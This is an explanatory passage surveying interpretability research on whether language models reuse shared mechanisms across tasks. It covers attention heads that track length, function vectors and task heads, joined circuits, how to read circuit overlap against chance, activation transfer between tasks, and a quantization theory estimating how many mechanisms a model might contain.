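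The model seems to store stated and inferred lengths in a similar format, but this comparison only measured similarity. A stronger test would take the stored length from the instruction to write a sentence, insert it into a prompt about strings, and check whether the model ends the string at the converted length.

To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text without deciding in advance what to look for. They built probes by comparing the average output of layer 18's attention heads at a given distance from the end of a sentence with their average output elsewhere. They ran the probes on 10,000 passages from a large text collection and on 5,000 chat conversations. Another language model summarised the passages that produced strong responses, and the researchers selected the ones they found interesting.

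The probes responded near the ends of cells in text tables, tweets embedded in news articles and the long hexadecimal strings that identify computer files. They also responded in haikus, a sequence of coin tosses and a number that the model was to round to about 15 digits. A tweet in a news article may have no marker showing where it begins, so the model has to recognise it as a tweet before it can apply any length limit.

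This is a good way to look for reuse because the researchers didn't choose the tasks in advance. But they did choose which results to present, and the probes read the output of the whole attention layer, which could include signals from heads other than the three. The search also involved no interventions. The evidence that the mechanism affects the output is therefore only suggestive for tweets, tables and haikus, though it is strong for requested sentence lengths and repeated strings.

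### The same design in another model

In an earlier study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model prose with line breaks at a fixed width. Suppose each line can hold 40 characters and the current one has 35. There is room for a space and "new", but not for a space and "nation". If the next word is "nation", the model has to predict a line break before it.

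1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to get 35, and infers the maximum width from the previous lines.
2. Attention heads compare the current count with the width. Each head responds most strongly at a certain distance from the limit, and together they indicate that about five characters remain.
3. The model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is likely to write next, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

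The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in their average activations. The heads in step 2 rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for the width at the right offset. In step 3, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This lets a simple boundary separate words that fit from words that don't, much as Qwen2.5 separates pairs of numbers by which is larger.

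When Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in the six-dimensional subspace, the model broke the line in a different place. Ablating the subspace did much damage only where the next token was a line break, as one would expect if the subspace is specific to this task.

Dunefsky and colleagues found the same arrangement of curves in Llama, including small ripples in how similarity falls off with distance. This suggests that training has produced a similar solution twice. It isn't an example of one mechanism serving several tasks, because the models have different weights. Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both studies, so they were looking for a pattern they already knew, but the Llama data fit it well.

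### Representing the task itself

A model has to infer the task from the prompt before it can use the right mechanism. Given "hot: cold; tall: short; early:", it must infer that the task is to find the opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified the function-vector heads that represent such a task. Researchers can extract this representation, called a function vector.

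1. They run many prompts with examples of the same task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. They use patching to identify the heads that matter most for performing the task.
3. They add up the average outputs of those heads.

Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples. Todd and colleagues found that this also works in ordinary text unlike the original prompts. Later studies, including *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation*, still rely on the method, but *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models.

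A related method takes the representation directly from the residual stream instead of from selected heads. Researchers call the result a task vector, which rests on the similar idea that the model first represents the task and then applies it to the new input (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026).

People can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "The antonym of early is", instead of examples. Davidson and colleagues, as cited by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), found that function vectors from instructions come mostly from different heads than those from examples. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues looked for heads that the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

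Yang and colleagues converted each head's output directly into scores for the words in the vocabulary. Some heads favoured words that describe the task rather than the answer, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualified for a task if, in at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on a list of words describing that task. This criterion is lenient, and the choice of words is partly subjective, although lists written by other language models gave comparable results.

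In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. To test whether the heads do the same job for both, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' output over prompts of one kind and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". When the output was scaled up, the model named the capital more often, and outputs from instructions and examples had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't help. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so they can't be the only way it represents a task.

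The strength of these heads' output helps explain why rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy so much. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly. Scaling up the heads' output corrected some wrong answers and made later heads that retrieve facts favour the right answer.

Ambiguous examples can activate the heads for a different task. In one prompt, Siri was paired with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, and the model had to complete the pair for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was its manufacturer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". When prompts included the missile example, the heads for producers were less active and those for countries were more active.

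The 73% overlap shows reuse between two ways of asking for the same task. Evidence of reuse between different tasks is more limited. One head in layer 16 favours "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a producer. It may represent the kind of answer required across tasks, but Yang and colleagues caution that a head can work differently in different tasks.

### Combining representations of tasks

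Some questions require two tasks in a row. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains a certain park, a model can first find the country and then its capital. Yang and colleagues identified the lexical task heads for "country" and "capital city" separately, then activated both sets. Across three such two-step tasks, this recovered 12% to 50% of the model's performance.

Todd and colleagues had earlier found that adding function vectors could sometimes trigger a more complex task. Both results suggest that a model can use the representations of two simpler tasks at the same time. They don't show that it can perform a combination absent from its training, because it is hard to rule out that a large model has seen similar questions. The researchers also supplied the combination themselves, whereas a model that combines tasks on its own has to work out from the prompt which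 ones it needs and in what order.

### Joining circuits for string edits

With a small model, researchers can control the training data. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to edit strings of symbols. The model learned ten operations, six of which apply to a single string.

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
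| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues searched for a circuit, a small set of neuron activations that could reproduce the model's output when all other activations were set to their averages. They then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one.

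Some joined circuits performed tasks better than either circuit alone. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but together they got it right 78% of the time. Joining swap and reverse raised accuracy on shift to 33%. Joining circuits could also lower accuracy. The reverse circuit reversed strings correctly 96% of the time alone, but only 45% of the time when joined with the swap circuit. Independent modules that a model can freely combine shouldn't interfere with each other this much.

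The joined circuit can't have succeeded at echo by performing one operation after the other, because repeating and then reversing A B C D gives D C B A D C B A, not A B C D D. The full model had learned echo in training, and the input still contained the word "echo", so joining the circuits may simply have restored enough of the network for its existing echo procedure to work. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that the second circuit shifts the activations of the first towards a form that the model can already use.

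A circuit that works for two tasks may contain two separate mechanisms rather than one shared procedure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can find one circuit that works for a mixture of two tasks, even when the circuit for each task fails on the other. Between 88% and 99% of the connections in these mixed circuits also belonged to at least one of the separate circuits.

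The copy operation provides better evidence of a shared part. Its circuit is the smallest of the ten and lies largely inside the others. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can copy strings, but the copy circuit can't do their tasks. On swap inputs, the copy circuit matched the full model fairly well over the whole output, scoring 0.64 out of 1. It scored 0.01 on the tokens where swapping and copying give different results, evidently because it was still copying.

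These experiments test what a researcher can assemble from a trained network. *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2021) describes tests of whether transformers can combine operations themselves, using the same set of string edits. The transformers generally did well when the test problems resembled the training problems, but had more difficulty when they had to generalise systematically or apply longer chains of operations. A model that has learned each operation may therefore not be able to chain them in new ways.

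The more recent *CircuitTree* (2026) joins many more circuits, though in a speech model. It merges 39 circuits for individual English speech sounds into one that transcribes consonant-vowel syllables. The original circuits weren't selected for syllables, and the merging method didn't optimise for them. This goes further than the echo result because the original model classified single sounds. But a syllable here is only two such sounds in a row, so the new task may require little more than doing the old one twice.

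### Learning to look up and add

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) distinguishes two conditions for handling new combinations. Training has to produce modules that aren't tied to the examples in which they first appeared, and one module's output has to work as another's input. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a model small enough to examine both conditions in detail.

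The transformer has two layers, with one attention head in each and an MLP block only in the second. It learned to solve problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", which combine looking up a variable with adding. The addition is modulo 59, so the model subtracts 59 from any sum of 59 or more. In this example, it should find that b is 17 and answer 36.

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, so the position of 17 comes to hold "b". The equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum and comes to hold "b" and 19.
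2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the position that holds a matching "b" and retrieves 17. It also retrieves the 19 from the sum itself.
3. The MLP block adds the two numbers, using Fourier features.

The lookup is a modified induction head that passes the number on for further computation instead of copying it into the answer.

The two mechanisms fit together because the MLP block receives almost the same input however the prompt supplies the numbers:

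MLP input ≈ v(17) + v(19),

where v(n) is the vector that the second attention head writes for the number n. It makes no difference whether 17 appeared in the sum or came from a variable. Exoo and colleagues found that the inputs for matching sums were nearly identical in direction. When they fed these vectors directly to the MLP block, without the rest of the model, it gave the right answer for 99.94% of all number pairs.

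### What the small model had to practise

Exoo and colleagues tested untrained combinations by removing about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training. If they removed 1 + 3, they also removed every problem in which variables stood for 1 and 3. The model solved 99.4% of the problems with the removed pairs. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum during training, and the model solved 99.6% of the problems that put those variables in those positions.

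The model had to see at least about a quarter of the number pairs in training to generalise to the rest. It also needed at least about one problem that added two variables for every five with plain numbers, or it didn't learn to solve two-variable problems reliably. So the model could apply a combination it had practised to new numbers and variables. The experiment doesn't show that it could have discovered the combination after learning only to look up variables and to add plain numbers.

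The order of learning also shows that a model can have a working lookup and a working adder and still fail on a new problem because the connection between them is unreliable. The model learned to add plain numbers in roughly the first 5,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, its accuracy on problems with variables jumped as it learned to look up their values. But it still failed when the variable b was the second term of the sum, a position that training had excluded. At the equals sign, the model attended too weakly to b, so the MLP block didn't get the right number. This improved only between about steps 14,500 and 16,000. In another training run, a different variable caused the errors.

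The network's design also makes sharing more likely than it would be in a large model. The small model has only one MLP block, so it almost has to use that block for both plain numbers and variables. A large language model has dozens of these blocks and could learn to add separately in several of them, although the addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B show that large models don't always do this.

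## When two tasks use the same parts, do they share a mechanism?

Researchers often look for reuse by finding a circuit for each of two tasks and counting the parts the circuits have in common. They treat a high count as a sign of a shared mechanism, as with the 78% of attention heads shared by the name and colour tasks in GPT-2 Medium. But some parts may appear in both circuits only because every task needs them. A model has to represent the words in its prompt before it can add, compare or translate, so the parts that do this early work will turn up in the circuits for all three. Disabling those parts would disrupt all three tasks even if the model did the rest of each task differently.

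### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose a model has 1,000 parts, and we pick two circuits of 100 parts each at random. Each part of the first circuit has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the second, so the circuits share about 10 parts. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 10 = 190 different parts, which gives a Jaccard index of 10 / 190, or about 0.05. In general, if each circuit contains a fraction *p* of the model's parts, the expected index is about

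p / (2 − p).

If two circuits of equal size were chosen at random, the number of parts they share divided by the number in either would be about 0.005 if each had 1% of the model's parts and 0.18 if each had 30%, so an overlap figure means little without the size of the circuits.

The formula assumes that every part is equally likely to be in a circuit, but discovery methods tend to favour MLP blocks. In Li and Subramani's study of five models and six tasks, the circuits for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. The addition circuit had 23 parts, all MLP blocks, and shared about 20 with the average circuit for another task. That gives an index of about 0.77, far above 0.05. However, the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two random sets of 23 would share 23 × 23 / 26 ≈ 20. The overlap is therefore no greater than chance once we know that both circuits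 are made of MLP blocks.

The same calculation doesn't explain all of the overlap in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 MLP blocks and 672 attention heads. Its addition circuit shared an average of 26 parts with the circuits for other tasks. Because it contained all 28 blocks, it automatically shared every block in the other circuits, about 18 on average. The remaining eight or so shared parts must be attention heads, but choosing heads at random would have given only about two.

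### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that a good circuit should use the same parts across examples of a task (consistency) and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks (specificity). Their tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying the indirect object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering easy and hard science exam questions.

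1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part with attribution patching and kept the top 10%.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples.
3. They ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks.

Their measure of consistency is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they calculate

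gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is off − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is off.

As a hypothetical example, if removing addition's own circuit lowers its score by 60 points and removing one of the other circuits lowers it by an average of 55 points, the gap is 5 points.

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
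| Specificity gap (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the same parts recur across examples, but ablating a task's own circuit harms performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit does. This is probably partly because the ablation removes so much of the model. Removing 23 of 26 MLP blocks would likely ruin performance on any task, even if each block contained a separate procedure for every task. The small difference therefore shows that these circuits don't isolate a task, but not that the tasks share a procedure.

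Neuron circuits give nearly the opposite result. They overlap very little between tasks, except between the two sets of science questions, and ablating them harms their own task far more than the others. But few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. The fixed circuit size may exaggerate this, because 10% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, and many of those probably contribute little. Circuit size can't be the whole explanation, though, since neuron circuits were much less consistent than component circuits at every size Li and Subramani tried. Ablating the neurons that do recur removed about half of the models' original accuracy, on top of the loss from ablating an equal number of random neurons.

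Indirect object identification was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Neuron circuits leave out attention heads, which perform most of the computation in the known circuit for this task. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests another reason. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own most important features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. Parts can therefore recur because the prompts have similar wording.

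Features didn't otherwise resolve the conflict between the two levels. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent (17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons). Addition accounted for most of that difference, with its consistency rising from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

Whether two tasks appear to share parts thus depends on the size of the parts. Even addition and science questions appear to share most of their MLP blocks, but almost none of their neurons. The low overlap between neurons isn't evidence against reusable mechanisms in general. Only one of the six tasks requires addition, for example, so there is no reason to expect the others to use the roughly 28 neurons that handle sums, months and hours in Llama 3.1 8B.

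### Parts that are exclusive to a task, and parts that all tasks share

Li and Subramani tested whether components that appear in one task's circuit but not in another's hold the first task's own mechanism. They took the components that appeared for every example of a task, compared the tasks in pairs, and ablated the shared and exclusive components separately. For five of the six tasks, the shared components mattered most, and ablating the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

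Addition was the exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and an average of 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. This fits the other evidence that models have dedicated mechanisms for addition, and it shows that the method can find a task-specific mechanism at the coarse level when one exists.

At the other extreme, 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If each circuit had contained the same number of MLP blocks but chosen at random, only about three would have appeared in all six, so some blocks seem to matter for all six tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a useful form, but they didn't examine what the blocks do.

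The other three components are attention heads. A head in layer 4 put 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text and less than 10% on the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it is very unlikely to be selecting the numbers to add or the name to copy. A head in layer 15 looks more like a reusable mechanism. It put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the names in indirect object identification and 47% on the truth values in logical expressions. The third head, in layer 9, attended unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These figures come from 16 prompts per task and show only where the heads attend. Even so, they show that a list of shared components can include both a head that gathers relevant information and one that does nothing recognisably related to the task.

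### Two methods, two circuits

The discovery method can affect a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with relevance patching, which resembles attribution patching but uses a modified version of the gradient. For the same model and task, the component circuits from the two methods had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that attribution patching found for two different tasks.

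The main contrast held when the method changed to relevance patching, with a specificity gap of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. It also held when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. But the percentage of parts that two tasks share applies only to the method that produced the circuits, so it is unsafe to compare percentages from studies that used different methods.

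### Different circuits for one mechanism

Overlap can also be misleadingly low. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task that should always use the same procedure. The model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers divided the words into four groups by how common they are in the training data, and added a fifth group that mixed all four. For each group, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

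Their method starts with the full model and removes connections between components one at a time, as long as the output barely changes. The resulting circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections appeared for all five kinds of input. However, when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words from the same group, the circuits differed almost as much as they did between groups. The average Jaccard index in that model was 0.385 within a group and 0.366 between groups.

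Overlap therefore has a ceiling as well as a chance baseline. These circuits contained about 2.8% of the model's connections, so random circuits of the same size would have had an index of about 0.014. The ceiling is 0.385, the index between two circuits for the same copying task and the same kind of words. An index of 0.366 between two tasks would be close to that ceiling, though a researcher might take it to mean that most of their machinery was separate.

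Redundancy can explain this. Suppose two heads, X and Y, can each pass the copied word to the output. If the method tests X first, it removes X because Y still passes the word, and then it has to keep Y. If it tests Y first, it removes Y and keeps X. The two circuits differ, even though the model may use both heads in the same way every time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences affected what the circuits could do. They started with the connections common to all kinds of input and added those found for only one kind, such as rare words. The added connections helped with other kinds of input 81% to 97% as much as with their own, depending on the model, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own. Internal activations from rare and common words were also interchangeable. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom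 specialization".

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one, so the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Their tests correctly distinguished these two mechanisms. However, the researchers treated each component as a single unit in their circuits, so they couldn't rule out that Pythia models use different features inside the same components for rare and common words.

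They also found that a common shortcut in testing circuits inflated the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut keeps every connection that leaves a selected component, even if the circuit includes only one of them. The test may therefore run many parts of the model that the circuit is supposed to exclude.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found a milder version of the same problem in GPT-2 small. In the standard account of indirect object identification, the model suppresses the name that occurs twice. The study used prompts in which both names occur twice, for example by adding that Mary was happy before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. Suppressing every repeated name would leave no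 answer, but GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" about 89% of the time.

The circuit for these prompts contained all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original one, plus 10 extra connections that carry information about the second "Mary". With a third "Mary" in the prompt, there were 20 extra connections. The mechanism evidently stayed much the same apart from the additional input, but the original description of it was too simple.

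Nainani and colleagues also ran the original circuit on the new prompts with the rest of the model ablated. It did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 compared with 2.12. The ablation had cut the connections that would have carried the information that "Mary" was repeated. The circuit could detect only the repetition of "John", so it correctly suppressed "John". The full model doesn't succeed this way, so a circuit's success on a second task doesn't prove that the model solves that task the same way.

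*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that averaging over many prompts can hide such variation by blending several mechanisms into one circuit. It proposes sorting the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. In one case in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for problems that combine three values also worked for problems that combine two, but the two-value circuit did not work for three. The paper also cites research on models that process both images and text, where the circuits for answering questions about images and about text were largely separate but did similar jobs.

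### Heads whose role changes with the task

Even when two circuits contain exactly the same heads, those heads may respond to different information in each task or affect later parts of the model differently. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in a prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. The model had to say either whether a path led from A to C through B, or whether A linked directly to C.

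The researchers chose three attention heads at increasing depths in each of five models. They shifted one head's output a fixed distance along a chosen direction and measured how the later heads responded. The responses changed with the question. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon model, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled when the question was about the direct link instead of the path, and its influence on the second went from negative to slightly positive.

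The question's wording alone could have caused these changes, so Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task without changing the words. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they asked about the first fact, then edited the activations in an early layer to resemble those for a question about the second fact. Heads in later layers that had responded to the first fact now responded more to the second.

They also built a simple formula for each prompt that predicts how a later head will respond to a change in an earlier one. In Gemma, a formula fitted to the current task had 53.6% less squared error than an average of the formulas for both tasks. In Qwen, it had only 5.0% less.

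A component can respond differently in two tasks while following the same procedure. For instance, a head that fetches whichever fact is needed to answer the question will respond to different facts under different questions. A component's influence on later parts can also vary with its inputs. A comparison mechanism, for example, should react strongly to a small change in one number when the two numbers are close, and hardly at all when they are far apart. The experiments therefore can't always distinguish a new procedure from an old one with new inputs. Some cases are clearer, such as the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, which help to choose the right name but slightly hurt the choice of colour.

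### When shared parts are shared machinery

Tasks that use the same parts may sometimes share a mechanism. Li and Subramani acknowledge that a lack of specificity could reflect how models work, because training may favour operations useful for many tasks. Ablating a reusable mechanism should harm one family of tasks and largely spare the rest, unlike ablating a part that every task needs.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that grade text. The models judged, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether two sentences had similar meanings and how positive a review was, and gave each judgment either as a rating from 1 to 5 or as a label such as "yes" or "no". The researchers treated the parts that the rating and label circuits had in common as a shared evaluator. When they ablated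 it, the ratings collapsed.

To test whether other tasks also needed the evaluator, they ablated it while the models answered factual questions, and compared the result with ablating the same number of randomly chosen parts. The table gives accuracy on clinical questions.

| Model | No ablation | Evaluator off | Random parts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
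| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In Gemma-3-12B, the evaluator is clearly entangled with factual knowledge. The other models show more separation between the two, though the evidence is not equally convincing for each model. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost about 30 points without the evaluator, which looks mild only because the random ablations did so much damage. Some of the random sets may have included blocks that every task needs. The three random trials for Qwen2.5-14B varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points, which suggests that a few blocks matter much more than the rest. The best evidence for separation comes from the two largest models, which kept nearly all their accuracy on the factual questions without the evaluator.

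Random parts from the same layers make a fairer comparison. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) made this comparison in Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Using prompts with long strings of the letters B and C, they found eight attention heads that made the model's preference between "yes" and "no" depend on how many of each letter there were. They then gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

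Heads chosen on a task without natural language therefore affected a decision about sentences, and their depth in the network doesn't explain the effect. The effect is modest, and reuse was far from complete even among the strings of letters. Heads chosen for one arrangement of the letters sometimes reproduced the effect of the counts in another arrangement very well, but sometimes made the match worse than no patch at all. For the task with reports, Li and colleagues patched in activations from other prompts with reports, so the experiment shows that the two tasks use some of the same heads, but not that those heads write their results in the same form in both.

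### Moving a result from one task to another

Inserting an intermediate result from one task into another gives much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than counting shared parts, because we can predict the specific answer the model should give. With ablation, we can predict only that accuracy will fall, and almost any damage can cause that. Patching a 14 from a plain sum into a question about some other month, for example, makes Llama answer "February", one particular answer out of twelve.

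The table compares what we would expect to observe under three explanations for why two tasks use the same parts.

| Observation | One shared procedure | Parts that every task needs | Separate procedures inside the same parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuits overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation harms both tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation spares unrelated tasks | Yes | No | Possibly |
| A result from one task works in the other | Yes | No | Unlikely |

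An attention sink's output carries no sum or comparison, so patching it shouldn't produce the predicted answer. If one MLP block contained separate procedures for months and plain numbers, they would probably write their results along different directions, and the later parts that handle months wouldn't be able to use the result of a plain sum.

A successful transfer doesn't show that the model reached the result by the same steps in both tasks. A model could recall 6 + 8 from memory but count forward six months from August one at a time, and still write 14 in the same place. To rule this out, researchers have to find the parts that produce the result and show that those parts respond to the inputs in the same way in both tasks. They have done this in some detail for the addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but for few other mechanisms.

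The inserted activation may also contain more than the intended result. If it includes a representation of the original task, the model may perform that task in the new prompt, and its output may match the prediction for the wrong reason. Moving only a small subspace reduces this risk, as does choosing prompts where continuing the original task would give a different answer from using the transferred result.

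A transfer also does not show how much the model normally depends on the shared result. A model may be able to use an inserted sum even if it usually reaches the answer another way. Ablating the parts that produce the sum can test this, as long as the control removes other parts of the same type from the same layers.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Two tasks may use the same procedure but store its results in different regions of the activation space, as seems to happen for different subjects with the grids that link people to their properties. Inserting one task's result into the other without correcting for this shift would then fail. A transfer may also fail because later parts of the model are set up to read a different kind of information at that moment, as the heads in Gemma and Qwen were when the question changed. Before concluding that two tasks have separate mechanisms,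 researchers would need to show that the transfer works between different prompts for the same task, and that correcting for a simple shift doesn't make it work between the two tasks.

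## Could a finite set of mechanisms explain most of what a model does?

The reusable mechanisms that researchers have traced in most detail each serve a few related tasks, but a language model can do thousands of things. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on models that people adapt to many uses, describes two views of how such a model works. In the "one model" view, it handles all its tasks with a finite number of general mechanisms, such as ones that assign meaning to words, compare quantities and perform arithmetic, so researchers could understand the model by describing those mechanisms. In the "many models" view, it is more like a collection of separate experts, which is the pessimistic case that Merullo and colleagues raised.

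The set of mechanisms in a model is trivially finite, because a network has a finite number of weights. It is much less obvious that the set is small enough for people to list, or that the list would cover most of what the model does. There is also a tradeoff between size and coverage, since almost any list can cover more if it gets longer.

### A theory of discrete units

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory that can be used to estimate the length of the list of mechanisms. Michaud, Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Loss measures prediction error as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

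Their theory makes three assumptions.

1. Predicting text depends on discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a unit or it hasn't.
2. Some units are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the list.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each unit follows a power law, so a few units are very common and a great many are rare.

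On this theory, the loss falls in many small jumps, one for each unit the model learns, but looks smooth when averaged over all text.

Michaud and colleagues first showed that this can happen in a small network. They built a problem with 500 subtasks, each of which required the network to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, with some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, mostly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. Because the researchers built the assumed structure into the problem, the experiment shows that the theory is coherent, but not that ordinary text has this structure.

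### How long would the list have to be?

Suppose that the share of tokens calling for the *k*-th most used unit is

p(k) = k^−(1+a) / ζ(1+a),

where *a* is a positive number and ζ(1+a) is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1. A list of the top *n* units then leaves out every unit after the *n*-th. Replacing the sum of their shares with an integral gives

share left uncovered ≈ n^−a / (a · ζ(1+a)).

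For *a* = 0.5, ζ(1.5) is about 2.61, so the uncovered share is roughly 0.77 × n^−0.5 and falls to 10% when *n* is about 59. For *a* = 0.1, ζ(1.1) is about 10.58, so the uncovered share is roughly 0.94 × n^−0.1 and doesn't fall to 10% until *n* is about 5.7 billion.

| Units on the list | Coverage if a = 0.5 | Coverage if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 25% |
| 100 | 92% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 53% |
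| 1 million | 99.9% | 76% |

Depending on *a*, then, a finite list could be a page long or far too long for anyone to read. The theory offers a way to estimate *a*. If every unit takes up about the same number of weights, *a* is also the exponent with which the loss falls as models grow. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across six Pythia models, so a model ten times larger has about 17% less loss. With *a* = 0.083, covering 90% of cases would take about 630 billion units, roughly a hundred times the number of weights in the largest model they examined.

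This figure may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, it applies to an endless list of everything that would help to predict text, and any actual model has learned only part of it. If a model has learned a million units and *a* is 0.1, the top 62,000 account for 90% of the times it uses any of them. Second, text is partly unpredictable, so no model can remove all of the loss. Leaving the unavoidable part out of the calculation would give a larger exponent and a shorter list.

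Perhaps most importantly, a unit in this theory can be a single fact. Knowing the capital of France and knowing the capital of Thailand might count as two units, even if the model retrieves both in the same way. A model could therefore have fairly few mechanisms that work on very many facts. Because the theory doesn't separate mechanisms from facts, we can't use it to work out how many mechanisms a model has.

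### Looking for the units in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also looked for the units directly. For each token a model predicts, one can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. If two predictions depend on the same weights in the same way, the model probably uses similar mechanisms to make them. The researchers sorted 10,000 tokens into groups on this basis, using the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights, not counting those that represent tokens.

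Many of the groups were coherent. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, and the tokens it predicted were different numbers. In most groups, the model predicted the same token every time, though usually for a recognisable reason.

If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory. But a small change in the exponent greatly changes the length of the list. Reaching 90% coverage would take 630 billion units at an exponent of −1.08, and about 8,400 at −1.24 (*a* = 0.24). The measurement is therefore much too imprecise to show whether anyone could write the list down.

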